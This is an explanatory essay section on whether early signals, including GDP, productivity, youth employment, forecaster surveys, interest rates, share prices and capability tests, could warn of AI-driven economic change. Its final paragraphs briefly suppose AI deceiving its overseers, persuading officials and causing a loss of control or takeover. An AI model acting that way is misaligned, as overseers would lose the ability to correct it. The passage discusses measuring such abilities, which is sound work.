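Six of the 12 indicators showed mild or strong evidence, compared with the two or three expected by chance if nothing had changed. But several of them overlap, since three concern the share of computing or software in the capital stock. The simulations also hold the trend flat after 2010, so an indicator can score highly just by continuing to rise as it did before modern AI. The two indicators that showed strong evidence are both continuing long upward trends. The lab itself sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

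Productivity figures show a similar pattern. US total factor productivity grew by about 1% a year over the five years to 2025, close to the rate Nordhaus reported. Carollo, Crane and colleagues find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI has had little effect on total productivity so far. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes older than generative AI. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

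AI's effects may be easier to see within one occupation. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and get it to users, so these tasks may now be the weak links in software. Some of the extra code could also be an investment that leads to more releases later. In that case the 30% gain is an early point on a J-curve and will grow, though it may not if the other tasks stay slow.

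Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks employment using payroll records from 25,000 US firms. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% a year in the least exposed. The youngest workers were only 7.4% of employment in these firms, so a large change among them hardly affects the total. Researchers disagree about what caused the decline among young workers. A Danish study found a similar decline, but it was no larger in firms that encouraged employees to use AI.

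### What economists and AI experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey of growth forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with outstanding records and 401 members of the public from October 2025 to February 2026. Participants forecast US growth based on everything they expected, then gave three more forecasts, one for each of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people.

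| Median forecast of US growth a year | 2025–29 | 2025–29 if AI progress is rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Even the highest figure in the table, 5.3%, is far below the 19% a year needed to double output in four years. The forecasts cover only the United States, but growth would presumably speed up in a leading country first.

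The 2025–29 columns are a poor guide to what happens after AI becomes very capable, because the rapid scenario only has to come true by the end of 2030. The last column is more informative. Fifteen years after machines surpass people at most tasks, the median economist expects the economy to grow by only 3.5% a year. If so, enormous changes in what machines can do would come long before any explosion in GDP, or without one.

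The economists' most common explanation was slow and uneven adoption, since electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. But they were far from certain. For growth in the late 2040s under rapid AI progress, the median economist gave an 80% range of 1% to 7%, and the median AI expert gave 2.3% to 9.3%. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it was about how fast AI would improve. Better forecasts of AI capability would therefore leave much of the dispute about growth unresolved.

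Some AI developers also expect a delay. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) describes Anthropic's scenarios, in which GDP growth ranges from slightly above normal to more than seven times its current pace. Anthropic doesn't say which scenario it considers most likely. Its co-founder Jack Clark expects the technology to keep improving very quickly but to enter the economy more slowly.

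### Could interest rates give an earlier warning?

Growth figures describe the past, whereas interest rates partly depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract savings. Economists often write this as

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth

where the real rate is the rate after inflation, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1%, θ is 1 and expected growth is 2%, the rate is 3%.

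Suppose investors become certain that growth will rise to 10% a year in five years' time. Average expected growth over the next ten years is then 6%, so the ten-year interest rate should rise to about 7% immediately, five years before GDP growth speeds up. Interest rates could also rise ahead of a catastrophe that never appears in growth figures, because people who think they may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save. In this simple model, a 1% chance of extinction each year adds about a percentage point to the rate.

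The signal is much weaker when few investors believe in the change. If investors gave the same boom only a 10% chance, the ten-year rate would rise by about a third of a percentage point. Central banks, government borrowing and worries about inflation can easily move it by that much. Rates therefore clearly reflect what most investors already believe, and would not rise ahead of a takeover that surprised them.

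The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds. It rated this indicator neutral in the June version of its tracker and mild in July. In both months it described rates as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range, so the change in rating probably reflects a small move across a threshold.

Even the direction of the effect on interest rates has caused some confusion. In Nordhaus's 2017 draft, interest rates fall to zero as growth accelerates, an idea he connects with John Maynard Keynes. But in his own equations, each unit of information capital produces more and more output, so investors could earn high returns by building machines, which would normally push interest rates up.

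Share prices can reveal expectations about particular uses of AI. Mukherjee, in *The AI productivity boom has begun*, describes work by Alex Blumenfeld, Jonathon Hazell and two other economists on companies that employ many programmers but don't sell software. They looked at whether higher spending on programmers' pay went with larger share-price gains when AI stocks rose. They estimate that by December 2025 investors valued AI's effect on software engineering as highly as a permanent 32.6% rise in software engineering productivity. This is evidence of expected gains before they appear in GDP, but investors can be wrong, and a share price reflects only the profits a company is likely to keep.

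### Which signs could come first?

| Sign | What it could reveal in advance | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth in leading countries | An acceleration that has not yet reached the world total | Anything that happens before AI is in wide use |
| Measured productivity | Early gains at firms that have finished reorganising | Progress at firms that are still reorganising |
| Capital's share of income | Machines taking over paid work before growth becomes extreme | Political and military power |
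| Capital's share of the electronics supply chain | An approach to machines that build machines | Changes that need few new machines |
| Jobs for young workers | Automation of particular occupations | Whether the lost jobs lead to higher output |
| Interest rates | A boom or catastrophe that investors expect | One that they don't expect |
| Share prices | Profits from particular uses of AI | Benefits and harms that don't affect profits |
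| Tests of AI capability | Abilities that could cause either faster growth or a point of no return | How long the effects will take |

If Kokotajlo is right that growth and a point of no return are both effects of AI capability, tests of the relevant skills should give the earliest warning of either. A programming test could help predict software productivity, but a test of whether AI can deceive its overseers or persuade officials would be more useful for predicting a loss of control. A high score on either test would not show how soon people would use the system or how soon it would act on its own.
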